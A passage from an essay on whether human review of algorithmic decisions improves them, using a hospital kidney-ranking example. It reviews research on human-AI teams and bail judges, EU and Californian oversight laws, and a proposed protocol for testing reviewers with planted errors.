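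Public scrutiny may not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were, just before the vote, much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon after the vote, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight such policies require. He adds that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can buy a doubtful program, assign an official to oversee it and call the arrangement safe, while the vendor and the policymakers escape some of the blame for what goes wrong. The successful 10% of bail judges are a reason not to treat his first point as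 universal, but they support his view that an agency needs evidence about its own reviewers before it relies on them.

### People working with AI on other tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments comparing people working with AI against each working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to gain where people were better than the AI and lose where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, which might have meant that the problem was fading.

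Newer evidence gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from a person working with AI would beat one from the better performer alone only about 40% of the time.

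There are several reasons to treat the second figure with caution. It comes from only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. The standard is also a little too high because it uses the better of two measured scores, which is sometimes better only by chance. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also differ greatly, and many involve people creating something with an AI rather than checking its verdicts.

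Still, the two comparisons show how a hospital could draw the wrong conclusion from a vendor's true claim that nurses rank patients better with its program than without it. The program might do better still on its own, so the hospital also has to test it alone to find out whether review is worthwhile.

Most of these experiments measure performance on tasks that can be scored, for example by accuracy or speed. The bail study is similar, because the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A nurse who overrides a survival prediction is in a similar position to a bail judge, because her decision can be checked against what happens later. If she objects that the ranking is unfair, no later event can show whether she is right. The evidence from courts cannot show whether she would be among the 10%, but it gives the hospital a reason not to assume that she would be.

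### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Some defenders of review would keep it even if it added errors. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that moral judgement cannot be codified, but they also have an objection to autonomous weapons that does not depend on that claim. They think it matters morally whether someone acts for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He follows every rule of war and kills only legitimate targets, yet it would seem better to send a soldier with decent motives. A machine has no vicious motives, but they argue that it does not act for moral reasons either.

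The example is persuasive about the soldier, partly because his hatred is repugnant, but it is harder to say that a formula wrongs Mr Hale by having no motives. People also chose the formula, perhaps out of concern for patients. A bigger problem for the defence of review is that a surgeon who approves every ranking without reading it does not act for the right reasons either, and neither does the nurse if her unease comes from liking Mrs Osei. If right reasons are what matter, the hospital needs a reviewer who has more than a feeling they cannot explain and understands why one patient comes first.

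Responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved. If a ranking is indefensible, patients reasonably want someone who can be blamed, disciplined or made to put it right. But giving the nurse final approval does not make it fair to blame her. If she had 30 seconds to decide, no access to the model's inputs and a manager who disliked delays, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who set up the review that way. The hospital could instead name a committee that is accountable for the whole procedure, including the decision to use it.

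Mr Hale may also be entitled to an explanation from someone who can listen to him and change the result. This is a strong reason for some kind of human involvement, because being told that "the computer decided" gives him no reasons to dispute. But it does not require a person to review every ranking beforehand. A doctor could meet patients who object, explain how the procedure weighed their case and correct errors on appeal. An appeal about a kidney would have to come before the operation, so the hospital might let patients check their records and the general rules while on the waiting list.

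A more accurate machine may wrong fewer people, which is an obvious objection to all of these arguments. In the first example, review added eight wrong rankings per 1,000, so eight more patients lost a kidney they should have received. Someone would have to tell those patients that the hospital accepted the additional errors so that a person could take part in the decision.

A defender can answer that a decision without a responsible person wrongs all 1,000 patients a little, including those who get the right result. People will disagree about how to weigh that against eight lost kidneys. But the conflict is often avoidable. A committee that answers for the rules and a doctor who hears appeals could give defenders much of what they want, without anyone changing rankings on a hunch.

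### What the public will accept

Patients' own preferences are relevant too, and many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. In the first of nine experiments in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray told some North Americans recruited online that a human driver would make life-and-death decisions on the road, and told others that an autonomous computer program would. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a very large difference (*d* = 1.60).

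Bigman and Gray's other experiments suggest that the aversion comes partly from people's belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. It persisted when participants read that the decision had turned out well, so it was not simply a fear of bad results. Describing the machine as more expert reduced the aversion, but only when its advantage was made especially obvious, and describing it as more capable of feeling had no such effect. People objected less when the machine only advised and a human made the decision.

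The experiments describe machines in a sentence or two. Attitudes may also have changed as people have become used to AI, but distrust has not disappeared. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies of 2,604 people, published in 2025, in which participants distrusted artificial moral advisers, especially those that gave utilitarian advice. A procedure that gives kidneys to whoever will gain the most years of life will probably seem utilitarian to patients.

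A hospital has to take people's discomfort with the system seriously, because those who distrust it may refuse to donate organs. But their discomfort is not evidence that the rankings are wrong, and keeping a reviewer to reassure them can mislead them. Patients may accept the system because they believe a nurse checks the rankings, when she actually approves everything in seconds.

### What the law requires

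Laws on human review usually require a person to be involved and sometimes specify what that person must be able to do. As of late October 2026, the rules on review in the EU's data protection law, its AI Act and California's new employment law do not require an organisation to show that review reduces its error rate.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, as a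 kidney ranking would. European data protection authorities still count a decision as solely automated if staff routinely apply the output without any real influence on the result.

The GDPR may change, because on 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amending it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a new law.

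Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific about what a reviewer needs. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, and disregarding or reversing it. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028. The date for a kidney-ranking program would depend on whether it counts as a medical device.

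California took a different approach in SB 947, an employment law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and that takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a written notice and a human contact, and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

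The reviewer may look at personnel files, work samples or witness interviews, all of which might reveal something the system missed. But the law also lets her corroborate the decision using only the data that produced the output. She then has no information beyond what the system used, and little chance of being the useful but less accurate reviewer described earlier. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* adds that the statute does not define "primarily relies", so the courts will probably have to. Senator McNerney's office presented the bill as a way to keep AI under human control, which is a different aim from making dismissals more accurate.

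Another measure, AB 1979, would be more relevant to a Californian transplant unit. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that the measure bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. A surgeon there could take the model's advice but would still have to make the decision.

### Testing the reviewers

A hospital can comply with all of these laws and still have reviewers who make its decisions worse. It can check for this by running a trial before it settles on a review arrangement and repeating the trial from time to time.

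1. The reviewer ranks the patients before she sees the machine's output. The software saves her answer, shows her the machine's ranking, and lets her choose again.
2. The hospital plants known errors among the rankings, using past cases so that no patient is at risk.
3. A panel counts both the errors she corrects and the correct rankings she spoils.
4. She records a reason for every override, or records that she has none she can state.
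5. The software sends unfamiliar cases to people instead of ranking them.

Ranking first shows what the nurse would have decided without the machine, and so whether its output changes her mind for better or worse. If she often gives up a first answer that the panel thinks was right, she is deferring too much. Ranking first may not stop this. If Albright is right about the consequences of disagreeing, a nurse could record one answer and then switch to the one that is safer for her. So the hospital should make clear that nobody will be punished for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong. She may instead stick to her first answer because she has already committed herself to it.

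Planted errors are needed to measure how many mistakes she catches, because in ordinary work no one knows how many were missed. The hospital could reverse the ranking in cases where the right answer is clear, or put a patient who has refused the operation back at the top of the list. It should also plant a pattern, such as a run of rankings that always puts patients from one district last, since the immigration officers hardly reacted when their tool changed systematically. Planted errors are usually more obvious than real ones, so her score will probably overstate the share of real errors she catches. The test is fairer with a few errors among many correct rankings, because if a fifth of the rankings are wrong, she will soon become more suspicious than on an ordinary day.

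For the third step, the panel only has to study the cases where the nurse overrode the machine, because only those can change the number of errors. In the first example, that means 68 cases instead of 1,000. For each case, the panel should see both rankings without knowing which was the machine's, and decide which is better. If it prefers the nurse's ranking more than half the time, review is reducing errors, at least by the panel's standards.

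Even so, small trials will often be inconclusive. A result of 30 corrections and 38 spoiled rankings could easily be due to chance. If those were her true rates, the hospital would need around 4,000 rankings for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. Few transplant units see that many patients in a reasonable time, so most would have to use past cases or combine their results with other units'. It is also risky to pick out the one nurse in ten who seems to beat the machine, because in a small trial she may only have been lucky.

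The recorded reasons show which kinds of override work. If the nurse repeatedly cites something the form leaves out, such as hidden reluctance, and keeps being right, the hospital can add it to the form. If she writes that the formula gives too little weight to waiting time, she is disagreeing with the rule, and the committee should settle that for all patients instead of leaving her to decide it case by case.

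The reviewer's overrides without a stated reason are the most direct test of whether her intuition should count in the decision. The hospital can hold these cases for a second look and have the panel count how often she was right. If her rankings prove better than the machine's clearly more than half the time over several hundred cases, the hospital has grounds to act on them even though nobody can explain how she makes them. If they don't, but she is still uneasy more often when the machine is wrong, the hospital can use her unease as a warning to check a case again.

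Sending unfamiliar cases straight to people divides the work instead of having one party check the other. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but this result was exploratory and does not show that the division caused the improvement. The hospital also cannot assume that people will do well wherever the machine does badly. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI system did no better than the system alone on unfamiliar examples in three difficult tasks. The hospital should therefore store the machine's ranking for these cases too, hide it from the people deciding, and have the panel compare it with their decisions. If the machine does better on some type of case, the hospital can return those cases to it.
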